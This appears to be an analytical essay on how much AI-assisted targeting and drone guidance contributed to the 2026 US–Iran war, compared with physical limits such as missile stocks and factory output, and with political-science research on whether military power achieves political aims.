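Maven's computer-vision software finds objects in images, while its language models work mostly with text and the results of other programs. The language models summarise intelligence reports, answer questions about the battlefield and draft courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the Pentagon's mapping and imagery agency, said they can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven, combined with Anthropic's model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran with precise locations.

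A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that peak daily use of the models had risen by 4,425%, or about 45-fold, to roughly 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Token counts measure how much text went through the models, which could rise because the models were useful, because each question pulled in more documents, or because agents repeated failed tasks. The Pentagon declined to give examples of what the work had produced in Iran.

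Accounts differ on which model the planners used. In June, Stanley told a federal court that Maven's "frontier workflows" had enabled American forces to hit 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions in 96 hours, and he credited Grok, xAI's model. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) notes that the *Washington Post* had named Claude. CBS News reported in March that Claude was the only large model then operating on the Pentagon's classified systems, and CSIS thought Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to that point. Stanley made his statement in a lawsuit that threatened the power supply of an xAI data centre, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The evidence suggests that the planners used Claude in the opening days, though they may also have used Grok.

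The Pentagon then replaced Claude after a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on its use. By September it had moved all of Maven's work to other models, according to the official in charge, who told reporters this had happened "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. If he is right, no single language model was essential to Maven, and much of its value may come from connecting the data.

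### How much of the pace came from AI

There is no campaign against Iran without AI to use as a baseline, so estimates of what AI added depend on what the war is compared with. Stanley compared it with army teaching that one fire-support cell, apparently that of a corps, can handle 13 or 14 targets a day. The campaign averaged about 25 times that. But many headquarters, air wings and ships took part, and he did not say how many targets each cell handled.

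CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says the United States had never conducted precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI "seemingly" made this rate possible. An academic told Fortune (2026) that the strikes would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" in that form without AI. Al-Monitor is more explicit that it is inferring AI's role, writing that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role.

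The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives some reason to doubt the claim of a record. A US Air Force tally lists 19,898 aimpoints struck in about a month, or roughly 640 a day, and about two-thirds of the bombs and missiles were guided. An aimpoint is a single spot that a weapon should hit, and one target can contain dozens, so the figure doesn't prove that the earlier campaign was faster. Most of the aimpoints were also struck to support advancing ground troops, who helped to find them. Still, the campaign shows that a large air force could sustain a very high volume of strikes without modern AI if it had enough staff. The claim is safer for the first day in Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the tempo that day at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion.

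Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that a new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021, and that Israel attacked half of them. By this rough comparison, the army generated targets 730 times as fast as before.

The number of targets Israel struck rose much less. According to Israeli army figures compiled by *The Guardian*, the army attacked 5,000 to 6,000 targets during the 51 days of the 2014 war and 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. The daily rate rose roughly fourfold, from about 100–120 to about 430. Kochavi's old figure describes ordinary years rather than wartime, so the two increases aren't strictly comparable. Israel also had far wider aims in 2023, which would have raised the number of strikes under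 any system. But the gap between the two increases suggests that the army was soon no longer limited by how fast it could generate targets.

American officials have drawn a similar lesson from Iran. Stanley now wants Maven to plan operations using a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. He says the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses of AI, but not yet at connecting its supply data all the way back to the factories (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

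The number of targets is also a poor measure of military effect, because planners usually strike the most valuable ones first. If each further thousand targets is worth 20% less than the thousand before, striking 12,000 instead of 6,000 adds only about 26% to the effect. Speed can still matter a lot for some targets. A launcher hit before it fires is worth much more than one hit an hour later, and an army that destroys most air defences on the first day loses fewer aircraft on every later day. Comparing how many launchers escaped before and after Maven was introduced would be a useful test, but the Pentagon has released no such figures.

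Iran's own campaign also suggests that attacks can be effective without AI. Amy McAuliffe, a panellist at a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event, argued that Iran had waged asymmetric warfare effectively with missiles and "dumb" drones, which fly to preprogrammed coordinates. People did the cognitive work for those attacks before launch, so the drones had to do very little.

### Drones in Ukraine

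In Ukraine, AI has had its clearest use in the engage step. Russian jammers can cut the radio link between a pilot and a drone, most often near the target. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) explains how Ukrainian crews get around this with a technique called pixel lock. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks it on the video while the signal holds. Software then compares the marked patch of the image with patches in each new frame, scores how likely each one is to show the target, and steers the drone towards the best match until impact. Jamming has little effect once the target is marked, because the drone no longer needs the radio link.

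Expensive weapons have used pixel lock since the 1970s, but in Ukraine it now fits on cheap drones. Auterion, an American company, joined with the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy Drone to mass-produce drones with pixel-lock software.

People still do most of the flying. A pilot who hands over to software for the last kilometre of a 10-kilometre flight has flown 90% of the way. The pilot also finds and chooses the target, often with help from the crew of a reconnaissance drone. Such a drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon in the sense of one that selects and attacks targets by itself. Developers in Ukraine have tested software that recognises targets or navigates without satellite signals, but there is little public evidence of how often crews let it choose a target.

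Nobody seems to have published a controlled measurement of hit rates with and without pixel lock. In 2025, Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that pixel lock raises hit rates from 10–20% to 70–80%, close to the figures Joshi heard from drone operators. That year, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill.

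These hit rates depend on whether they count every drone launched or only those that get close enough to lock on. If 20 of 100 drones hit without AI, software that raises the total to 80 has to turn 60 of the 80 failures into hits. But some of those drones failed because of bad batteries, high winds or enemy fire, long before a target came into view. If instead half the drones get close enough to lock on and 80% of those hit, the rate for all drones launched is 40%. The fictional brigade with 5,000 drones a month would then score 2,000 hits, twice as many as without AI but half as many as at an 80% rate.

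Both armies also counter jamming without AI. Since 2024 they have flown large numbers of drones that unwind several kilometres of thin fibre-optic cable behind them, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and full control until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break, and the drones still need skilled pilots. But it can do a job that would otherwise fall to software, although the argument about AI usually assumes that software will replace hardware.

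### Computing as a wartime supply

A drone with pixel lock carries its own small computer, whereas Maven needs data centres. The Pentagon official James Mazol said that Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Stanley said in May that whether computing capacity could keep up had replaced the enemy as his biggest fear. In DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, he called computing a bottleneck and worried about running out, but he did not say that it had run out during the campaign.

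Mazol said at a September conference that the Pentagon has a harder problem than companies do, because it can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. An army also can't build a secure data centre during a 38-day war. Stanley said new computing infrastructure usually takes three to five years, so the capacity to meet a sudden rise in demand has to exist beforehand.

More computing power would not remove every limit on what the Pentagon gets from AI. One official estimated, in an interview with Vincent, that work which takes 20 minutes at home with a paid AI subscription takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on access, such as being unable to build agents or connect the Pentagon's general AI portal to an inbox.

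Data centres have also been targets. According to Stanley's written statement, Iranian drones and missiles struck commercial ones in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. The Pentagon's answer is the "AI Arsenal" in its 2027 budget request. It would combine national centres of more than 100 megawatts, regional centres of more than 10, and containers of up to one megawatt that troops can carry by truck or ship. The containers would be easier to move and replace after an attack, but matching one national centre would take at least a hundred of them.

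## Production, stocks and attrition in recent wars

In the war with Iran, American forces used some missiles far faster than factories could replace them. Production records show which inputs ran short and how long replacement takes. They are less useful for measuring the value of thinking, because nobody recorded how many missiles a better plan would have saved, though a rough estimate is possible for a single weapon.

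### What the Iran war used up

The scarce missiles that mattered most were Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles, which hit distant targets on the ground, and Patriot, THAAD and Standard interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. The Pentagon keeps its stock levels secret, so CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates them from budget documents. It adds up about 20 years of deliveries, then subtracts 5% for training and testing and the reported use in earlier campaigns.

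Herald Business' *US military burns through 80% of THAAD missiles* gives CSIS's estimates of interceptor stocks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Munitions Used vs. Iran Will Take Years to Replace* gives the cruise missile stocks. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS study, gives the recovery dates and most of the output figures. It dates from May, before renewed fighting used up more missiles.

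| Missile | Prewar stock | Used or left | Output per year | Planned output | Back to prewar stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | 2,330 | 759–827 left in late July | about 620 | 2,000 | 2029 or later |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 left in late July | 96 | 400 | End of 2029 |
| Tomahawk | about 3,100 | over 1,000 used by April | under 200 | over 1,000 | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | about 4,400 | about 1,100 used by April | about 500 | not given here | Within about a year |

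Other counts only partly match CSIS's. Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that US forces had fired about 1,700 Patriots by mid-July, according to Yeni Şafak's *US fires 70+ Patriot missiles in single Iranian attack on Jordan*. That roughly fits CSIS's figures if about 100 new missiles arrived during the war. But Sada El-Balad's *نيويورك تايمز*, an Egyptian summary of *New York Times* reporting, gives more than 1,500 used and just under 1,700 left, about twice CSIS's remaining stock. CSIS leaves out up to 400 older Patriots, which explains less than half of the gap. For THAAD, CNN's sources say that US forces used 80% of the stock, but CSIS's figures imply 38–48%.

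The Congressional Budget Office estimates from public data that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of its combined stock of Patriot, THAAD, SM-3 and SM-6 interceptors since June 2025. It expects rebuilding the stock to take at least five years (Military Times, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*, 2026).

These shortages didn't stop the campaign. CSIS concluded in April that enough missiles remained for any plausible scenario in the war with Iran, and that the danger was in a later war, especially one with China. But the shortages did affect decisions. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, raised the issue with President Trump in July, around the time Trump pulled back from a major strike. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026) reports that commanders now use their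 interceptors sparingly. The White House denies there is a shortage.

### How long the Patriots would last

By the ceasefire of 8 April, after 39 days, US forces had fired nearly half of their Patriots, as Winkie (2026), in *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted*, reports from a CSIS analysis. If that means 1,100 missiles, they fired about 28 a day, and

days until exhaustion = 2,330 ÷ 28 ≈ 83.

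New production would add only about three days to this. Lockheed Martin built 620 Patriot interceptors in 2025, but about half of its output goes to other countries, so the United States gets less than one a day.

Replacing the 1,100 would take 43 months at half of Lockheed's 2025 output, or 55 months at the 20 a month the Pentagon was receiving in July. If Lockheed reached its planned 2,000 a year and sold them all to the United States, replacing them would take less than seven months, but the company doesn't expect to reach that rate until 2030.

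An average like 28 a day can mislead, because the rate depends on how much the enemy fires. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but a week into the war its launches had fallen by 90%. Small Wars Journal's *Magazine depth* (2026) reports a Payne Institute estimate that THAAD interceptors would run out within a month at the rate of the first 16 days. By CSIS's count, more than half were left at the end of July. Use can also jump in a single attack. US forces fired 60–70 Patriots during one Iranian attack on Jordan, and the stock of late July would have covered only about twelve attacks of that size.

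### Planning faster and choosing better

At the launch rate of the first 39 days, the prewar stock of Tomahawks would have lasted about 120 days. If AI had let American planners work twice as fast, and daily launches had doubled as a result, the stock would have run out in about 60 days and hit the same number of targets.

Hitting launchers earlier can still save interceptors, though. If an enemy starts by firing 200 missiles a day, and air strikes on its launchers halve that number every two days, it fires about 800 in all (200, 200, 100, 100, 50, 50 and so on). If faster planning lets the strikes halve the number every day, the total falls to about 400. A defender who fires two interceptors at each missile would then save 800 interceptors, more than a year of Patriot production.

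This argument holds only if planning, rather than a lack of aircraft within reach, delayed the strikes. It also assumes that launches fell because Iran had lost launchers. Iran was still firing ballistic missiles in the summer, so part of the March decline may have come from commanders saving missiles.

Choosing what to shoot at can also make the stock last longer. According to i24NEWS's *US has used "virtually all" long-range precision missiles in the Iran war*, American commanders have begun to let missiles through when they are heading for unpopulated parts of a base. If they let a third of the missiles through, Patriot use would fall from 28 a day to about 19, and the stock would last 125 days instead of 83.

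Crews can also save interceptors by firing them one at a time. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, two fired together stop a missile 96% of the time. A crew that fires the second only after the first misses has the same success rate but uses 1.2 interceptors on average instead of two. Combining both methods would make the stock last about 208 days. But a ballistic missile in its last seconds often leaves no time for a second shot, and software can't shorten the first interceptor's flight.

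These large gains required no extra hardware, and no factory could have matched them during a 39-day campaign. Although the supply of interceptors was fixed in the short run, good decisions about using them still had a high marginal return. That return shrinks as the obvious savings run out, because a crew still has to intercept a missile that is heading for a barracks.

The same applies to bombing. Once American forces had destroyed enough Iranian air defences, they switched from JASSMs, at $2.6 million each, to guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 and deliver the same 1,000-pound payload. They could not switch sooner because the bombs have a much shorter range. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for stopping ballistic missiles.

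### What holds up the factories

JASSM cruise missiles ordered in the 2027 budget take about 53 months to deliver: about six to sign the contract, 36 to produce and deliver the first missile, and 11 more to deliver the rest of the batch. If AI eliminated the contracting delay, about 47 months would remain. AI might also shorten the 36 months, because part of that time is queueing. CSIS says that lead times were historically about 24 months and grew when orders exceeded capacity.

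Production capacity depends on the scarcest input. For example, each interceptor needs a rocket motor and a seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target. If suppliers triple seeker output but increase motor output by only 50%, the factory can make only 50% more interceptors. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* identifies solid rocket motors as the biggest current constraint. Northrop Grumman has become a second supplier of motors for the Patriot, and Lockheed is placing a $14.7 billion order with Boeing to triple seeker production.

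Production of explosives and propellant is hard to increase quickly because few plants make them. The United States stopped producing TNT in the 1980s and has only recently started work on a new plant. Output also depends on skilled labour. Park notes that running existing lines at full rate means hiring more people and clearing supplier bottlenecks. A shortage of specialised chips can delay production of missile seekers, whereas cheap drones mostly use commercial chips. Energy probably limits data centres more than it limits missile assembly, although making metals and chemicals takes a lot of energy.

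Having the design doesn't remove the delay. In July, President Zelensky discussed building Patriot missiles in Ukraine under licence from Lockheed, but Defense One reports that such an agreement would produce no usable missiles until 2030. Ukraine would face this wait despite having skilled engineers, an urgent need, and Lockheed's help, which a country that stole the design would lack.

CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* traces some of the shortage to decisions made after the Cold War, when the Pentagon planned for short regional wars and encouraged its suppliers to merge. The number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five. Munitions also fare badly against ships and aircraft in competition for funding, because ships and aircraft are visible for 30 years while missiles are stored in bunkers. Over the past decade the United States ordered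 an average of 86 Tomahawks a year.

Better foresight in 2015 could therefore have put more missiles in stock by 2026, which lends some support to the claim about cognition. But lack of foresight was only part of the problem. Many analyses had warned that stocks were too small for a war with China, and Senator Susan Collins said at a hearing that her committee had known about the shortfalls for some time. According to a retired general quoted by Winkie, Congress had still not appropriated any money by July to replace the missiles fired in the war. The 2027 budget request would fund 2,798 Patriots, by the count in The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026). That is about four and a half years of output at the 2025 rate.

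### Drones as ammunition

Cheap drones have much shorter supply chains. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000, according to the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026). President Putin said in April 2025 that Russian industry had made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024.

Losses are just as large. In 2023 Watling and Reynolds of RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Today's output would replace those losses in a day, but most drones are now one-way weapons, which armies use up like shells. An army that launches 10,000 a day needs 10,000 new ones a day, however skilful its pilots are. Better guidance reduces the number of drones needed for each hit, but the army still needs a continuous supply.

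The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each. The Army wants at least a million by 2028. Ukraine makes about 340,000 drones a month. Since cheap drones need no special technology, Scharre blames the gap on an American defence industry that is bad at building cheaply and expanding quickly. Much of the hobby-drone industry is Chinese, and even the expensive American models often contain Chinese parts. China also dominates the supply of lithium batteries and of the strong magnets that small electric motors need. AI could help to design a motor with weaker magnets, but somebody would still have to build the factories to make it.

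### Jammers, cables and nets

The contest between drones and jammers in Ukraine shows how the time needed for thinking and for manufacturing limits the speed of adaptation. The dates below are approximate because both armies improvise and units differ.

| Step | When | Thinking needed | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled attack drones | Mass use during 2023 | Turning a racing drone into a weapon | Airframes, batteries, explosives |
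| Small jammers on vehicles and trenches | Common by the winter of 2023–24 | Finding which frequencies the drones use | Transmitters, aerials, power supplies |
| New radio frequencies | Weeks for each change | Finding a gap in the jamming | Often just a new radio module |
| Fibre-optic drones | First captured example in March 2024, large numbers from late 2024 | Very little for the basic idea | Spools holding kilometres of fibre |
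| Nets over roads, shotguns, hunts for drone crews | Spreading from early 2025 | Choosing what to protect | Netting, poles, guns, more drones |

A small jammer can drown out a strong transmitter because the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 100 metres from a jammer and 10 kilometres from its pilot, and both transmit at equal power, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger when it reaches the drone. Pilots can switch to another frequency until the enemy notices. The enemy can jam more frequencies at once, but this leaves less power for each.

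Steering a drone through a fibre-optic cable removes the radio link that jamming disrupts. Armies have steered anti-tank missiles by wire since the 1950s, so a good engineer, or a good language model, could have suggested the idea as soon as jamming became common. Ukrainian specialists had a captured Russian example to study in March 2024, but Ukrainian units did not receive such drones in large numbers until about a year later. Some of that year presumably went on testing and on persuading officers that a drone could drag a cable across a battlefield. The rest went on finding fibre, building machines to wind it, and retraining crews.

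Pixel lock, the other countermeasure to jamming, still requires a small computer on every drone, but once the computers are installed, a software update can improve the whole fleet.

If a new countermeasure takes four months of analysis and design and eight months of manufacturing, AI that does the analysis and design ten times faster shortens the cycle from 12 months to 8.4. If a software change takes three weeks to write and one week to install, the same speedup in writing it shortens the cycle from four weeks to 1.3. An army with better AI therefore gains most where weapons already in the field can accept new software. This gives the enemy a reason to respond with something physical, such as netting, which a drone can't get through just by updating its software.

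### Could AI loosen the physical limits?

The best reply to the limits described so far is that they reflect today's factories, which AI could change. Some of that change needs no new technology. Park puts the maximum production rate for Patriot missiles with existing tooling and facilities at 2,000 a year, about three times current output, so much of the obstacle lies with suppliers, staff and orders. Software that predicted the next shortage a year ahead could help with all three.

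AI can also make it easier to switch to cheaper weapons. A LUCAS drone, copied from an Iranian design, costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles. Its warhead weighs 40 pounds, so 25 drones carry as much explosive as one JASSM for about a third of the price, although 25 small explosions won't destroy a deep bunker. Scharre puts the price of interceptors used against drones at about $125,000 for the Coyote and $15,000 for the Merops, compared with $4 million for a Patriot. RAND's Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, think large numbers of cheap systems like these could help the United States defeat a major power with bigger forces, if the Pentagon changes how it trains, organises and buys.

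CSIS is more cautious about cheap weapons, because they don't stop ballistic missiles. *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles* (Novelly and Williams, 2026) reports that experts don't expect either low-cost munitions or the new production deals to fix the shortage immediately.

The most ambitious version of the reply is *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They describe what might happen after AI can do all cognitive work. At first, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that this system could double about once a year with today's physical technology, and faster as the technology improved. Eventually, they suggest, machines that build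 at a molecular scale might double within days or weeks.

This would connect better designs to a much larger arsenal, as Aschenbrenner's argument requires. A tenfold rise in Patriot output would replace the 1,100 missiles in about two months. A system that doubled every year would be 32 times as large after five years, and if a country started a year before its rival, its system would stay twice as large as the rival's for as long as both kept doubling at that rate.

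A rough calculation suggests that doubling the number of robots every year would be hard. The buildings and machines of a rich country are worth about three times its annual output. If the country put all its output into more buildings and machines, they would grow by a third each year and double in about two and a half years. Robots wouldn't need houses, and their factories could run all night, so a faster rate isn't absurd. But mines, power stations and chip plants would have to double along with the robots.

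Economists who expect slower growth focus on such bottlenecks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another. In their main projection, faster automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise be. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years.

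Neither estimate directly tests Forethought's scenario, because Acemoglu considered AI that takes over a modest share of existing tasks, and Jones and Tonetti let automation spread gradually, whereas Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI does all the thinking and robots later do all the manual work. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for the research group Epoch in 2023, reached an intermediate conclusion. They found growth of 30% a year or more plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but didn't think high confidence was warranted. The main disagreement is therefore over whether any important physical task will stay hard for machines, and AI's success at cognitive work doesn't settle that.

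Even if Forethought is right about yearly doubling, that growth would matter little once a short war had begun. Over the 39 days of the campaign against Iran, a factory system that doubled every year would have grown by about 8%. One that doubled every week would have grown nearly fiftyfold, but growth that fast requires the molecular machines. Until those exist, an industrial explosion would affect a short war mainly through weapons stockpiled beforehand, and rivals would have had years to watch the factories being built.

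## What wars achieved politically

A country that could replace its missiles as fast as it fired them would still have to use its military capability to achieve its political goals. Several studies have measured how often stronger states do this, and the 2026 war with Iran is a case in which the stronger side also had AI.

### War as an instrument of policy

Clausewitz's best-known claim in *On War* is that war is the continuation of policy by other means. A government fights to get something, so in his view its aim should determine how it fights and how much it is willing to sacrifice. If the sacrifices exceed the value of the aim, the government should give up the aim and make peace.

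Choosing aims is a different problem from choosing means. An AI can compare two plans for taking a port by their expected casualties, but deciding whether the port is worth 5,000 lives requires what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment.

Each choice affects the other. Clausewitz wrote that an aim has to adapt to the available means, so a government that learns 20,000 people would die taking the port may settle for something less. He also distinguished between the enemy's army, territory and will. An army can destroy another army and occupy its territory, but the war isn't over until the enemy government or people decide to accept the result.

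### When strong states lose

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger. He measured strength as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's score to allow for its other commitments. A war counted as asymmetric if the halved score was still at least five times the opponent's. In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops, so the ratio was

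(194 × 2.5 ÷ 2) ÷ (19 × 0.256) ≈ 50.

The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Arreguín-Toft explains this by how the two sides' strategies interact. Each side can fight directly, against the enemy's armed forces, or indirectly, against the enemy's will to go on. The table gives the winner his theory predicts:

| | Weak side defends with regular forces | Weak side wages guerrilla war |
|---|---|---|
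| Strong side attacks the enemy's forces | Strong side | Weak side |
| Strong side attacks civilians or bombs to break their will | Weak side | Strong side |

Strong states won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but lost 63% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others, so the strong state's public had more time to turn against them. In Vietnam, American troops usually destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in pitched battles. The North's leaders studied those battles and moved more of their resources into the guerrilla war.

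An older theory, by Andrew Mack, is that weak states win because their survival is at stake and the strong state's isn't. Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves a distant war is vital, and that Mack's theory can't explain why weak states win more often than they used to. But Arreguín-Toft's own theory explains only a small part of that trend. Mismatched wars rose from 6% of the total in 1800–49 to 22% after 1950. At the win rates above, this would raise the weak side's share of victories from 26% to 33%, but his data show it rising from about 12% to 55%.

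His coding also favours the theory. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side. He also classed a bombing campaign as an attack on civilians if it kept killing them after damage assessments had cast serious doubt on whether it was working. Some campaigns therefore fell into that category partly because they were failing.

If he is broadly right, an AI could help by predicting the enemy's strategy and proposing the right response. But an army trained and equipped for tank battles can't become a counterinsurgency force just by changing its plans. The theory also implies that the response most likely to defeat guerrillas is to attack civilians, which many governments would refuse to do.

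### Brute force and compliance

Patricia Sullivan's *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) looks instead at what the strong state wanted. Brute force is enough to capture a port or overthrow a government, but other aims, such as making a state abandon an ally, require the target to comply. Sullivan argues that when an aim requires compliance, the outcome depends more on the target's resolve. That resolve is hard to judge before the war, so strong states are more likely to underestimate what winning will require.

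Suppose a government will accept up to 10,000 casualties. Its staff can estimate from the size of the garrison that it will suffer 3,000 to 5,000 in taking the port. It might suffer from 2,000 to 30,000 in making the enemy abandon its ally, depending on how stubborn the enemy is. If every number in that range is equally likely, the government has a 29% chance of success. Weapons that halve its casualties would raise the chance to 64%. Greater capability therefore helps even when the aim is to make the enemy comply, unless the new weapons also make the enemy more determined.

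The data fit this argument fairly well. *Patricia L. Sullivan*, the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of her research, reports that major powers' interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75% of the time. Those that needed compliance lasted 36 months and succeeded less than half the time. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* describes a later study of 126 wars by Sullivan and Michael Koch, in which fewer than a third of those fought to impose a political outcome succeeded.

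According to the University of Georgia's *Power play*, Sullivan's statistical model was right in 80% of 122 conflicts. It gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the 1991 Gulf War. If 60% of such interventions succeed, always predicting success would be right 60% of the time, so the model's advantage would be only 20 percentage points. Governments also announce several aims and change them during the war, so a researcher has to decide which one counts. Governments may also choose brute-force aims mainly when they expect an easy victory, which would make such aims look easier than they are.

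### Coercion by bombing

Air power is the part of war in which AI-assisted targeting has gone furthest, and bombing by itself can't occupy anything. If it is to achieve a political aim, it usually has to persuade the enemy to give in. In *Bombing to Win* (1996), the political scientist Robert Pape wrote the target's choice as

R = B × p(B) − C × p(C).

R is the value of continuing to resist, B is what the target hopes to keep by resisting, and C is the damage it expects to suffer. The p's are the probabilities of B and C. The target should concede when R falls below zero.

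For example, a government holds a province worth 100 points to it and thinks it has a 60% chance of keeping it. Bombing has a 90% chance of doing it 30 points of damage. R is then 60 − 27 = 33, so the government fights on. Doubling the damage lowers R to 6, which is still not enough to make it stop. If the attacker instead destroys enough of the government's army to cut its chance of keeping the province to 20%, R falls to −7 and the government gives in. Pape uses "punishment" for hurting the target and "denial" for thwarting its military strategy.

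Pape's *Hammer and Anvil* looks back on his book about 40 air campaigns from the First World War to 1991. The book found that when coercion worked, it was usually through denial, which means thwarting the enemy's military strategy. Punishing civilians rarely if ever succeeded, and killing or isolating leaders seldom did. His best comparison is Vietnam, where three years of bombing from 1965 failed to stop the North's support for guerrillas. Similar bombing in 1972 killed fewer civilians but helped bring the North to the negotiating table. By then the North had switched to a conventional invasion, which depended on troops and supply lines that aircraft could hit.

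Denial works best when ground troops force the enemy to concentrate its army, because aircraft can then destroy it. Pape thinks precision weapons have made this combination of air and ground forces much stronger, but have added little to the coercive effect of hitting political or economic targets, which air forces could already destroy with enough unguided bombs. AI that finds targets faster should have much the same effects.

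*'Bombing to Win' at 25* (Venable and Lukasik, 2021) collects the main objections to Pape's argument. Pape counts bombing as a success only if the enemy gives in well before complete defeat, so the bombing of Germany counts as a failure even though it made the Allied armies' advance much easier. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman think he gives too little credit to bombing that reinforces other kinds of pressure. Enemies have also learned since 1991 not to mass their troops in the open, which leaves fewer targets for denial.

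The war over Kosovo in 1999 is the most disputed case. Serbia gave up the province after 78 days of NATO bombing, without a ground invasion. Venable and Lukasik credit NATO's shift to bombing targets deep inside Serbia, along with diplomatic and economic pressure. Pape thinks the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, feared a ground invasion, for which NATO was widening roads and moving troops to the border.

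Even successful denial doesn't produce a settlement. In late 2001 a month of strikes on the Taliban's leadership achieved little, but American aircraft and Afghan ground forces then broke its front lines within days. The United States remained superior on the battlefield for almost 20 years but never reached a settlement that the Taliban would keep or that the Afghan government could enforce. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, even though the United States had given the Afghan government its own air force.

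### The war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, President Trump gave several aims, including destroying Iran's missiles and changing its regime. Israel also wanted Iran to dismantle its nuclear programme and stop supporting armed groups such as Hezbollah. The table draws mainly on a Reuters analysis in Telegraph India's *Iran war*, with details from AP's *Here’s where things stand after a tentative, 2-week Iran ceasefire took effect* (2026).

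| Aim | What the war did | Position in mid-June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End the nuclear programme | Left the highly enriched uranium in Iran, probably buried at sites bombed in 2025 | US intelligence thought Iran could build a weapon in under a year, as it had after the 2025 strikes |
| Destroy missiles and drones | Destroyed about a third in the first month, and probably destroyed, damaged or buried another third | Production was years behind, according to the US military, but Iran was still firing missiles in June |
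| Break the conventional forces | Destroyed 161 naval ships and 82% of air defences, and grounded the air force | Largely achieved |
| Cut off allied militias | Added little to what Israel had done before the war | The militias were weaker, but Iran refused to stop supporting them |
| Change the regime | Killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day | His son Mojtaba had succeeded him, and the theocracy survived |

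The missile figures are rough. Reuters put Iran's prewar stock at 2,500 to 6,000 ballistic missiles, and AP quoted an estimate of 8,000 to 10,000, so a third could be anywhere from about 800 to more than 3,000.

The war also created a new problem when Iran used mines, drones, speedboats and missile boats to close the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's traded oil. Sinking most of Iran's navy didn't reopen the strait, because Iran only had to make the passage look dangerous. If a tanker and its cargo are worth $200 million and the voyage earns $2 million, a 1% risk of losing them cancels the profit. Even air strikes that cut the risk from 10% to 1% would therefore leave the owner with no reason to sail. Iran reportedly charged up to $2 million a vessel for safe passage.

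KIOS's *What has the U.S. war with Iran accomplished?* (2026) reports that Pakistan brokered a two-week ceasefire that began on 8 April. The United States then blockaded Iran's oil exports to put pressure on it. In mid-June Trump signed a memorandum at Versailles. According to the Greek news site Reporter, the memorandum offered sanctions relief in return for Iran's promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and set no limits on Iran's missiles or allied militias. Negotiators had 60 days to settle the nuclear details, according to The Week's *Strategic success or failure?* (2026).

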